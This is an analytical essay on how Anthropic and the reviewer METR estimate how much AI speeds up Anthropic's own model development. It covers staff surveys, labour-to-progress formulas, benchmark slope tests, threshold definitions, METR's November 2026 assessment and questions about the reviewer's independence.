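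The trial does not provide a correction for Anthropic's 4x. Subtracting 40 percentage points would leave 3.6x. Alternatively, we could treat the error as a ratio. The developers thought they were working at 1.25 times their normal speed when they were really at about 0.83, so they overstated it by a factor of 1.5, and dividing 4x by 1.5 gives about 2.7x. The trial doesn't show which method is better for different people using much better tools.

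### Faster work and more valuable work

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. It asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI and how much more valuable their work had become. The median answer was 3x for speed but 1.4x to 2x for value, depending on how METR worded the question.

Someone can truthfully report a large speedup even if AI has done little for their research. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of her week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, her week's work would have taken 0.9 + 3 = 3.9 weeks, so her speedup is 3.9x, but her research may have benefited very little. METR guesses that Anthropic's staff may have been calculating their speedup this way.

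METR's results also show how hard these questions are to answer. METR asked respondents how long the same value would have taken to produce without AI, and what fraction of the value would have remained. The two answers should have been equivalent, but they differed substantially. About two thirds of respondents failed at least one of METR's checks for careless or contradictory answers, most often by giving an impossible breakdown of their working time. METR removed only the ten worst responses, and most of its main results did not depend on that cutoff.

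METR also looked closely at the seven people who reported, on two or more of the questions, that AI had made their work at least ten times more valuable. It could see the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. It doubted two others because their descriptions did not match what it knew of current agents. One person did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this had increased the speed or quantity of the work rather than its value. The other two had not given enough detail to judge.

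METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the 2025 trial, which found that AI slowed people down, and METR leans weakly towards this explanation. But they may also have overcorrected, or do work that AI helps with less. If working at an organisation known for that finding can lower people's estimates, working at one that expects AI to transform research could raise them, even if everyone answers honestly.

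The respondents don't represent technical workers in general. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have had unusually strong views about AI. Around 70% were paid, an average of $200. Looking back, their median estimate of their uplift in March 2025 was 1.3x. This is close to what the developers in the 2025 trial believed at the time, and above what METR measured in that trial. The two groups did different work, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that people who misjudge their uplift may still misjudge it when they look back.

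### Whether staff have a reason to shade their answers

Employees who own shares had a financial interest in a high estimate, but one person could barely change the result. If one of 130 respondents doubled their answer, the geometric mean would rise from 4x to about 4.02x. Exaggerating for money would make sense only if many people did it together, and nothing suggests that they did. Shared optimism about the company is a more likely influence, and it could raise everyone's answer a little without anyone thinking about the share price.

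The question about replacing a researcher put more pressure on each person. With only 16 respondents, one "yes" would have changed "none of them" to "one of them", which is much harder to dismiss. The survey was also not anonymous, since Anthropic could directly message the five people whose answers stood out. An employee who wanted to avoid extra work for the company or an awkward conversation had a reason to choose the lowest option. Another might have said "yes" because they thought Anthropic should be more careful. The February results don't show whether people answered from these motives or were honestly confused by the question.

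Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a much smaller number than his staff, although he had far more to gain from a high share price. In a podcast interview in February 2026, he guessed that coding models gave a total speedup of perhaps 15% to 20%. The Opus 4.6 system card, published the same month, reported a mean productivity uplift of 152%. He seems to have meant the combined effect on the whole company's progress, which would be smaller than the effect on each person's work, but he still chose to talk about the smaller quantity.

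### One workforce, two questions

The Mythos Preview card reports two surveys of Anthropic's employees, one with a high result and one with a low result. The first produced the roughly 4x uplift estimate. In the second, Anthropic asked 18 people whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One thought it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software.

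People tend to overestimate when asked how much more productive they are, because the question has no upper limit, it reminds them of tasks that went well, and a large number is flattering. Asking whether a model could replace a colleague is likely to produce a low estimate, because one serious weakness is enough reason to say no. Staff may also be reluctant to say that a program could do a colleague's job, or the job they had a few years ago.

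Employees can correctly report a large uplift from AI and also say it couldn't replace them, because replacement requires AI to do the whole job. If AI did three quarters of a researcher's work instantly and perfectly, she would finish in a quarter of the time, an uplift of 4x, but AI would still fail at the remaining quarter. A developer could therefore get an impressive figure by asking about uplift, or a reassuring safety assessment by asking about replacement, even if every employee answered correctly.

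Anthropic published both the 4x figure and the results on replacement, but it treated them differently. In assessing the threshold, it argued that the 4x would translate into much less overall progress (the next section examines this calculation), but it took the results on replacement as consistent with being below the threshold. It suspected that the five higher answers would have come down if it had discussed them with the respondents, as had happened with Opus 4.6, but it did not do so this time. When it investigated claims about research contributions, it concentrated on claims of success, and it acknowledged that this introduced some selection bias. It could easily have checked whether the low answers were also mistaken by contacting some of the people who gave them.

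Anthropic relied less on surveys for Mythos Preview than it had for Opus 4.6. It based its decision mainly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees its safety framework, who drew on conversations with employees and observation of their work. A well-informed person can weigh employees' opinions more carefully than a survey allows, and can ignore someone who has obviously misread a question. But Anthropic admitted that it was hard to show others what this judgement was based on. METR could criticise the wording of a survey because it could read it, and would have had much less to examine in an executive's overall impression.

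The employees' descriptions of what the models did badly are easier to trust than their numerical estimates. For both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, staff reported that the model struggled to manage week-long tasks with the usual ambiguity, understand the organisation's priorities and show good taste. They could notice these problems without having to imagine a month without AI, and Anthropic could illustrate some of them with records of what the model had done.

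## Which choices in the calculation raise or lower the result?

To publish a figure for how much AI speeds up its research, a developer has to turn records, test scores and staff opinions into a single number. It makes at least six choices in doing so, and each has one defensible option that raises the figure and another that lowers it.

| Choice | Helps a large figure | Helps a small figure |
|---|---|---|
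| Quantity | How much faster staff do their present tasks | How much faster the models improve |
| Baseline | No AI, or a slow period in the past | The previous model, or the fastest period in the past |
| Combining individual gains | Let fast tasks make up for slow ones | Let the slowest task hold back the rest |
| Converting uplift into overall progress | Assume that people's work matters most | Assume that computing power matters most |
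| Cause | Credit AI unless something else explains the gain | Credit AI only when the evidence proves its role |
| Threshold | Set it on staff productivity | Set it on sustained overall progress |

### What to measure and what to compare it with

Whether a new model appears better than an older one on the same test can depend on which of the older model's scores is used for comparison. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a test of how much models can speed up a piece of low-level code. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 190x with the standard software around it and 427x with an experimental version. Mythos Preview reached 399x with the standard software, which is about twice the older model's first score but slightly below its second. Anthropic published all three numbers but did not use them to decide whether Mythos Preview had crossed the company's research-automation threshold.

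The choice of baseline can matter even more. If each new model makes staff 1.3 times as productive as the previous one did, then after five models they are 3.7 times as productive as they were without AI. A survey that compared each model only with its predecessor would show 1.3x every time.

To cross Anthropic's threshold, progress has to be twice as fast as both of the company's baselines. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic's models now gain 24 points a year on some scale, that it would expect them to gain 10 without AI, and that its best sustained rate without AI was 14. Progress would be 2.4 times as fast as the first baseline but only 1.7 times as fast as the second, so Anthropic would not have crossed the threshold.

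The calculation also requires choosing when the period without significant AI help ended. METR's baseline for Anthropic ran from March 2024 to October 2025, as Mowshowitz reports, but Anthropic's staff were already estimating an uplift of 1.5x in August 2025. If AI was speeding up progress by then, a comparison with that period understates the speedup relative to having no AI.

### How individual gains add up

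Suppose AI makes a researcher's coding ten times faster, that coding used to take half her time, and that the rest of her work goes no faster. Three ways of combining these facts give three answers:

- If she needs coding and everything else in fixed proportions, Amdahl's law gives about 1.8x.
- If extra coding can partly replace the rest, for example by letting her try ten versions of an idea without working out beforehand which is best, her gain could be the square root of ten, or about 3.2x.
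- If she still codes for half of each day and somebody averages the speedups over those hours, the result is 5.5x.

The last figure is her current work acceleration, which overstates how much more useful she has become. The other two depend on how well one kind of work can replace another, and nobody has measured this accurately for AI research.

In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic leaned towards the first answer. It argued that narrow AI abilities were unlikely to speed up its progress dramatically, because so much talent and computing power already went into improving models. For a dramatic speedup, AI would probably have to be able to replace many senior researchers, or have extreme and consistently useful abilities in a core area of research, and Anthropic expected to notice abilities like these. This is a reasonable guess, but a company that starts from it will need stronger evidence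 before it accepts a large estimate of the speedup.

### From faster staff to faster progress

Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, published a formula for this step. Let L be the serial labour acceleration and C the factor by which computing power for experiments has grown. Then

research speed = L^a × C^(1 − a)

The exponent a, between 0 and 1, sets how much people's work matters compared with computing power. If both grow fourfold, research goes four times faster for any a. If only people's work grows fourfold, research speeds up by less, and by much less if a is small. Greenblatt thinks a is about 0.55 but finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible.

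He also estimates that research produces about two thirds of AI progress and that larger training runs produce the other third, which faster staff don't affect. So

overall progress = 2/3 × research speed + 1/3

With a labour acceleration of 4x, unchanged computing power and a = 0.55, research speed is 4^0.55, or about 2.14x, and overall progress is about 1.76x. The table shows this calculation for all three values of a.

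| a | Overall progress at 4x labour acceleration | Labour acceleration needed for 2x overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34x | about 21x |
| 0.55 | 1.76x | about 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 2.09x | about 3.7x |

The same 4x can therefore give a result well below Anthropic's 2x threshold or just above it, depending on the exponent, which Greenblatt is unsure of. A developer that wanted a small figure would choose a low exponent.

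The assumption that research produces two thirds of progress matters less. If research produced only half of progress, a 4x labour acceleration with a = 0.55 would give 1.57x, and if it produced four fifths, 1.91x. With the share at two thirds, doubling computing power while labour accelerated by 4x would make overall progress about 2.3x as fast, but part of that would come from buying chips.

The result also depends on the form of the equation. Greenblatt uses a Cobb-Douglas function, in which faster staff can always make up for scarce computing power to some extent. He considers this closer to the truth than the more general CES form, in which the modeller also sets how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. If they replace each other fairly badly (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5) and labour keeps its weight of 0.55, a 4x labour acceleration speeds up overall progress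 by only about 1.47x. Even infinitely fast staff would give only about 1.8x without more computing power.

Greenblatt's best guess for Anthropic's true labour acceleration in April was about 1.55x, which his formula converts to about 1.18x overall progress. That is within the 15% to 20% range Amodei guessed in February, though he was talking about earlier models.

### Would doubling take ten times the uplift?

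In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic converted its staff's estimate of about a 4x uplift into a speedup in overall progress. Using its best estimates of how strongly progress responds to researchers' output, it concluded that progress was less than 2x as fast. It said that reaching 2x this way would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger" than the one it observed, or about 40x.

If the 4x means serial labour acceleration, Greenblatt's formula reproduces that claim only if a is about 0.25, which is lower than any value he called plausible. That value is calculated from his formula; Anthropic did not publish it. It would make computing power three times as important as people's work, and a 4x labour acceleration would then speed up progress by only about 1.28x. With a = 0.55, a 40x labour acceleration would speed up progress more than fivefold, although Greenblatt trusts the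 formula only up to about 30x. He also understood that another public model, from the AI Futures Project, needs a labour acceleration of about 8x to double progress.

On the other reading, the survey mostly captured employees' general impressions, and Anthropic meant that its staff would be answering 40x by the time progress had really doubled. Greenblatt thought that would be reasonable, but that Anthropic should say so. We can then learn little about a from the claim. A survey answer of 4x could correspond to a real labour acceleration of 1.55x, and an answer of 40x to about 5x.

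Anthropic may also have used a different kind of model. It wrote in the card that returns to research effort diminish over time, whereas Greenblatt deliberately left this out and calculated the speed of progress at a single moment. Including diminishing returns raises the uplift needed for a lasting doubling. The CES form could also explain the claim. With the same poor substitution as before and a weight of 0.62 on labour, a 40x uplift doubles the speed of progress and a 4x uplift multiplies it by about 1.57. Anthropic's claim is therefore defensible, but readers can't check it because Anthropic did not publish the model. Greenblatt asked it to publish the model or allow an outside review.

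A later survey allows a rough test of the formula. In October, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* With a productivity gain of 12x, the formula gives overall progress of about 2.9x if a is 0.55 and about 1.6x if a is 0.25. METR's estimate, that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their former rate, falls between the two.

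This doesn't settle the value of a, because the employees may have overestimated and did much of the work behind that rate with weaker models. But Anthropic's April claim implied that staff would report about 40x when progress doubled, and they reported 12x when METR found progress close to doubling. That suggests the April estimate was too high.

### The slope test

Anthropic can skip this conversion by measuring how fast its models improve. It began doing so in the Mythos Preview card. Its method has four steps:

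1. Combine the results of about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Item response theory, a statistical method also used to compare pupils who sat different exams, puts the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model on one scale. Anthropic calls the result the Anthropic ECI, or AECI, after the Epoch Capabilities Index that it adapted.
2. Keep only the Anthropic models that set a new record.
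3. Choose a break date, and fit one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it.
4. Divide the later slope by the earlier one. A result of 2 means that scores are now rising twice as fast.

Anthropic ran the test with three break dates, the releases of the three models before Mythos Preview, and got results between 1.86x and 4.3x. With the break at Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, but the line after the break covered only the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so Mythos Preview's score largely determined its slope. That score was unusually uncertain because few of the benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model precisely.

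A late break date gives a large figure if the newest model is unusually good and a small one if it is disappointing. No single date is correct, so publishing the results for all three was right.

The result also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Anthropic used the ones it regularly tracks, and called this selection its greatest source of uncertainty. The score can also miss gains in a model's ability to do AI research. In the August risk report, Anthropic described an unreleased model, Model 2, that was only 1.5 points ahead of its best earlier model on the AECI, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored far above Mythos Preview's 54.8%. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, guesses that Anthropic had not given the model many general skills because it was meant for internal use. If so, the AECI understated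 what the model could do for research.

Leaving out unreleased models also lowers the figure. Anthropic reported a ratio of roughly 1.7x in the card for a Haiku model, and it rose to about 1.9x when METR added unreleased models. Leaving out models that set no record can raise the figure, because a weaker model that arrives soon after a very strong one would pull the later line down. For example, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7, which came out just after Mythos Preview, was about 1 point above the old trend, while Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it.

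### A jump or a faster trend

Opus 4.7's score raised the possibility that Mythos Preview was a single leap and that the underlying pace had not changed. Over a short period, the slope test has trouble distinguishing a single leap from a faster pace. Suppose a developer's models gain 14 points a year, and one unusually large training run then adds 6 points at once. Six months later, the models have gained 13 points, 7 at the old pace plus the 6. That is a slope of 26 points a year, or about 1.9x the old pace. The figure falls to 1.4x after a year and 1.2x after two, although the pace never changed. A real change of pace would not fade like this, so a developer has a good reason to wait before declaring a doubling, but waiting also suits a developer that wants to report a small figure.

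With more data by November, METR concluded that a jump alone did not explain the acceleration. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos Preview and a steeper line after it, and got a ratio of 1.63x. dprkay then started the steeper line ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, because researchers need time to learn to use new models and the next models take months to train. This gave a ratio of 1.69x. On this view, progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached roughly 2x only recently. But dprkay warned that the error bars were very wide and that the whole pattern could be noise.

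### Who has to prove the cause

Under Anthropic's rule, a steeper slope is not enough to cross the threshold. The company wanted to detect a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of AI, and more staff or more chips could also make progress faster. In April it therefore counted only "AI-attributable" acceleration, and gave four reasons why the steeper slope at Mythos Preview did not qualify:

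- The people behind the advances it could identify told it that they had made them without significant help from AI.
- The slope reflected the contribution of earlier models, not of Mythos Preview.
- An uplift of 4x for staff did not translate into a doubling of progress.
- Early claims that the model had made major research contributions had shrunk when Anthropic looked into them.

The interviews are the most direct evidence but the hardest for outsiders to check, because Anthropic kept the details of the advances secret, though it gave external reviewers more information. Interviews may also give humans too much credit, since few researchers like to credit a program with their best idea.

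Greenblatt objected to Anthropic's argument about earlier models, which was that even if AI had caused the change, "the model it would implicate is not the one we are assessing". He thought this was backwards, because if weaker models had already accelerated research a lot, a stronger one should accelerate it more. He called this a minor or moderate problem, and Anthropic did not rely on the argument alone. But a developer that always used this argument could never find that a new model had crossed the threshold, because each model's effect would show up only in its successors' scores.

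Dividing credit is also hard when several causes act together. Suppose a new training method alone would make progress 1.5 times as fast, AI assistance alone would make it 1.33 times as fast, and the two together would double it. If we start with both and remove the AI, the pace falls from 2x to 1.5x, so AI accounts for half of the increase. If we start with neither and add the AI first, the pace rises from 1x to 1.33x, so AI accounts for a third.

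This case would fall below the threshold on a strict reading of "AI-attributable." Under the wording that Zinner describes, it could cross the threshold, because automation need only plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The policy therefore requires less proof than Anthropic seemed to demand in April.

Anthropic's later cards still used the stricter phrase. In July, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration". In September, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that Anthropic's internal measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". Taken literally, that could be true even if progress had doubled and AI had plausibly caused a substantial part of the increase. Anthropic may have used the phrase as shorthand for the wording of its policy, but quoting that wording would have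 made this clear.

According to Zinner, Anthropic was fairly confident in its August risk report that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speedup, but believed that AI had been a key factor in keeping up the faster pace since. If the speedup came from a burst of human ideas that would have faded without AI, then AI has contributed a lot without making progress faster than it was just after the burst. That contribution would show up if current progress were compared with progress in a world without AI, but not if it were compared with the months just after the burst.

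Part of the 2025 speedup may plausibly have come from training models to reason through a problem before answering, rather than from AI assistance. In November 2026, the writer nostalgebraist pointed out in the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models had also begun to improve about twice as fast in 2024. OpenAI introduced reasoning models that year, when coding agents were too weak to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's models went through a similar change only in late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later.

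This explanation fits Anthropic's own view of 2025. It accounts less well for the rise in METR's ratio when METR included the newest unreleased models, unless the method was still producing gains.

Hiring is another possible cause. Two of the 11 Anthropic researchers METR quoted mentioned it as one of the biggest factors, by dprkay's count, and a third favoured an explanation unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. Each remaining alternative is a reason to report a small figure if Anthropic must show that AI caused the gain, but if it must show that something else did, each one has to be large enough to account for the gain.

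### Where the threshold sits

A 2x threshold is easier to reach for staff productivity than for overall progress. If Anthropic had set its threshold at a doubling of staff productivity, the median employee's estimate in its February 2026 survey would already have met it. Greenblatt's formula, with a = 0.55, requires a labour acceleration of about 5.3x to double overall progress. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires a fivefold rate of progress, for which the same formula gives a labour acceleration of about 34x, a little beyond the range in which Greenblatt trusts it. Both companies can defend measuring overall progress because it is closer to the danger they worry about, but this choice also lets them report very large productivity gains while staying well below their thresholds.

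When an estimate is close to a threshold, small choices in the calculation can decide which side it falls on. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below the 2x threshold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from Anthropic's figures, which is 0.03 below the threshold, whereas counting unreleased models moved the slope ratio by about 0.2. The estimate was therefore too uncertain to show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

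Anthropic could settle doubtful cases in advance by deciding which mistake is worse. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called the threshold an early warning, and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low even though they had plausibly crossed it. If Anthropic wrongly declares that it has crossed an early-warning threshold, it does some safety work sooner than necessary, but if it wrongly denies crossing one, it loses preparation time that it can't get back. Anthropic therefore has good reason to treat doubtful cases as crossings.

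Anthropic moved towards this approach with its November declaration, which it based on expected progress. The day before, in the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the card concerned one model and the declaration concerned where the company expected its research to go. But Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to repeat the calculation behind the declaration.

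## What have outside reviewers found?

On 5 November 2026 METR published two reports on Anthropic, both drawing on the company's nonpublic evidence. The *Independent Assessment* estimated how fast Anthropic was improving its models and how much of that speed came from AI. The other report checked Anthropic's public claims about automated research in its August risk report.

### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

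METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff. Anthropic also gave METR figures on headcount and AI use, measurements from its training runs, the computing power used for each kind of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for future ones.

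According to the Associated Press's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's capabilities had begun to grow faster and how much of any acceleration came from AI. METR thought a marked acceleration would be surprising because research tends to give diminishing returns and much of a developer's progress depends on adding computing power, so going much faster would probably take a remarkable increase in something else.

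To answer the first question, METR used the same benchmark index as Anthropic's slope test, the AECI, and compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. It also included models that Anthropic never released. The Indian Express lists three recent ones: Model 2, which finished training in July, Model 3, in August or September, and Model 4, in September or October. Because unreleased models have no launch date, METR dated each one by the day when most Anthropic employees could use it.

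METR didn't test these models itself. Brinsa notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to them and instead worked from records and interviews. Anthropic could decline individual requests, although METR got more access than it had expected. METR therefore interpreted the scores independently but relied on Anthropic to have measured them correctly.

### An estimate of about two

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though some disagreed. METR called the estimate very uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x.

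The estimate is a judgement based on several kinds of evidence, including benchmark scores. Since October 2025, these scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x), so Anthropic made about two years of progress in one. In April, Anthropic's own slope test found a similar speedup of 1.86x when it placed the start of the speedup at Claude Opus 4.5. But Anthropic then had only a few months of data after that point, while METR had a year.

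The true uncertainty is wider than the confidence interval, which, as Brinsa explains, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. The result also depends on METR's assumptions about the relative difficulty of the benchmark tasks. Under other assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1x, almost no acceleration, to 2.9x, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

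When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4x. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations. Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, or its earlier scores may have understated how good its models were. If the earlier scores were too low, Anthropic's recent progress looks faster than it was. A developer whose scores understate its progress for a few years can appear to accelerate when the scores catch up.

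METR also acknowledged that Anthropic may have improved unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025. In that case, part of the doubling would be a return to a normal pace.

Another important limit is that the finding covers only "well-specified tasks", which a program or a language model can grade automatically, such as fixing a bug when a test shows whether the fix works. METR was less sure what the acceleration meant for messier work, such as choosing a research direction, and warned that it might therefore have overestimated the overall speedup. It might also have underestimated the speedup, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the index has at times understated how much models improved in practice.

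### How much METR credits to AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considered this number very uncertain. METR was much more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025, so the 80% applies to October 2026, not the whole year.

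The evidence for AI's share of the speedup came largely from people's accounts. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that the team used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more of them. Testing more ideas is a plausible way for AI to speed up progress. But Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speedup came from AI, and some pointed to hiring.

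METR gave little weight to the October staff poll in which people reported being about 12 times as productive with AI. Staff voted by adding emoji reactions to a Slack message, which takes almost no thought, and one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. According to The Indian Express, the figure was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The increase might mean that the newer model was much better, or that people were excited about it.

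If progress is twice as fast as before and AI supplies 80% of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would be going 1.2 times as fast as before. AI therefore multiplies its pace by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. The table applies the same 80% share to the low and high figures that would not have surprised METR.

| Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | Pace without AI | Factor due to AI |
|---|---|---|
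| 1.3x | 1.06x | 1.2x |
| 2x | 1.2x | 1.7x |
| 3x | 1.4x | 2.1x |

By this calculation, AI alone would have doubled Anthropic's pace only if the total speedup were about 2.7x or more. That is within the range METR considered possible but well above its central estimate. METR did not present its result this way, and the 80% figure may not hold across the range.

The Indian Express described the unreleased models as the systems behind the acceleration, but they can't have caused most of Anthropic's progress since October 2025, because they finished training between July and October 2026. Researchers must have done most of that work with older models. The unreleased models are still good evidence of how fast Anthropic is progressing.

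So far AI has mainly helped people do research. METR understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, the Associated Press reports, although researchers described early signs that it soon might. METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data, or the computing power for training and experiments that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, and found none that looked significant. But it was not confident in this finding, because its understanding had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

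### Whether Anthropic's September finding was wrong

In September, Anthropic reported in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling attributable to AI. Six weeks later, METR concluded that progress had roughly doubled. Both findings can be true, for four reasons.

METR's figure of about two covers acceleration from all causes, while Anthropic's statement concerned only the acceleration due to AI. With METR's central numbers, AI multiplies progress by about 1.7, so Anthropic's statement would be literally true.

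They also looked at different models, because METR counted the newest unreleased ones. Model 4 finished training in September or October, so Anthropic may not have had the model's scores when it published the Opus 5.5 card on 22 September.

The baselines differ too. METR compared the present with the average pace over one fixed period. Anthropic's threshold also uses its fastest sustained pace without significant AI help, which is harder to double than the average if its early progress was uneven.

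METR gave its best guess, while Anthropic reported what its measures had or had not shown. A company that waits for its data to show a sustained doubling will be slower to find one than a reviewer who estimates what is most likely.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than her colleagues had in their reports. Mowshowitz quotes her as writing that, from her reading of the assessment and of Anthropic's policy, the threshold for dramatic acceleration "has already been crossed". The 80% guess easily meets the policy's requirement that automation plausibly explain a substantial part of a doubling. It is less clear that the pace meets both baselines, though the policy also lets Anthropic count progress it expects but has not yet observed.

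METR had a stronger objection to Anthropic's August risk report, which covered models as of 15 July. It found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) relayed Anthropic's public position that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and described this as "early signs" of acceleration. That is a reasonable summary of the public report but a poor description of the company, whose private central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

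Anthropic therefore understated the speedup compared with its private analysis. It may not have understated the true speedup, which could be 1.4x or lower if METR's less favourable assumptions are right. METR's criticism is about what readers could learn from the report, so it holds even if the private estimate was too high.

The evidence does not show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. It gave the private version to METR, knowing that METR would publish a review, and then let METR quote its admission that it might already have passed two. A company that wanted to hide its doubts would probably have withheld or redacted that admission. But Anthropic had known since the summer that its estimate was close to the threshold, and it could have told the public so in August without revealing any research secrets.

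### What Anthropic replied, and what it removed

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied on the day the reports came out. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat, he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though he gave no figure. He said that Anthropic had begun the process with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating, and that METR had reached its conclusions completely independently. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy. Five days later, Anthropic said it had crossed the threshold.

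He also defended the redactions, which keep evidence from rivals but also from readers who want to check METR's reasoning. METR wrote that some redactions were "challenging to describe clearly" without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

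The missing evidence matters more because much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. A different group of competent reviewers could have seen the same material and settled on 1.5x or 2.5x, and the public could not tell which group had reasoned better. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which readers need to judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

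### Estimates made without access

People outside Anthropic had been arguing about acceleration since the spring. Soon after Claude Mythos Preview came out, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might be starting to accelerate, but that it was "too early to tell" because Mythos Preview was a single data point and its lead might have come from an unusually large increase in computing power that Anthropic could not repeat.

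The doubt was reasonable for someone who could see only released models. METR could test it because it had Anthropic's records of computing power and the scores of later models. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule out a single step up at Mythos Preview with no change in the underlying pace, though the public models alone still allow it.

Greenblatt, whose formula was the best public method for estimating the speedup, had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, according to Mowshowitz. METR's central estimate is far higher, but METR considered 1.3x possible, so Greenblatt would only have to be slightly wrong for the two to agree. His expectation might prove closer to the truth if the acceleration is smaller than it looks on benchmarks. The gap could come from his guess about how much AI helps each researcher, from the formula that converts this into overall progress, or from causes other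 than AI. METR's published evidence is too thin to tell which.

Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. This surprised him, because people inside the companies had been warning of one for months. But reviewers who change their minds after seeing the data are more convincing than reviewers who find what they expected, and METR's team moved towards a larger estimate.

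The assessment covered only Anthropic, so it can't show whether OpenAI's figures are too high or too low. METR investigated OpenAI's agents in August, but it studied how they behaved during the break-in at Hugging Face, not how much they sped up research.

### Money, friendships and vetoes

Donations fund METR, which takes no payment from the companies it reviews. Its *Featured Research* page lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have given it access and tokens. Developers charge for the use of their models by the token, a small piece of text, so free tokens amount to free use. METR used the tokens it got for the Anthropic assessment mostly to analyse data.

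Access to unreleased models' scores is probably a stronger influence on METR than the tokens, because METR could buy tokens from a developer but couldn't buy that access. A reviewer that wants to be invited back has a reason to be polite, and Anthropic decided whether to invite METR and what to show it.

Some METR staff also "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", according to a METR disclosure quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). METR works out of Constellation, a research centre that hosts some staff of AI developers. Gyges argues that METR would have to withdraw from much of its work on Anthropic if it had to meet the legal standard of independence for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. He also considers METR too small for the job and objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

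The November reports support some parts of Gyges's September argument better than others. Two and a half people is a small team to examine a company of Anthropic's size, and METR could not compel Anthropic to answer a question or leave a passage in. But METR publicly contradicted Anthropic's description of its own speed two weeks before the company's shares began trading, which a captured reviewer would be unlikely to do.

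The contradiction also did Anthropic less harm than it seems. METR told investors that Anthropic was improving its models faster than the company had admitted, which may have been welcome news to people about to buy shares. So a reviewer's willingness to criticise a company's speedup figures isn't enough to show independence. Stronger evidence would be a METR estimate that both contradicted a company and disappointed its investors, such as a small speedup at a company that had advertised a large one. METR also exists to assess the risks of advanced AI, and a finding of rapid acceleration makes that work look more urgent, but its low initial expectations suggest it didn't set out to find one.

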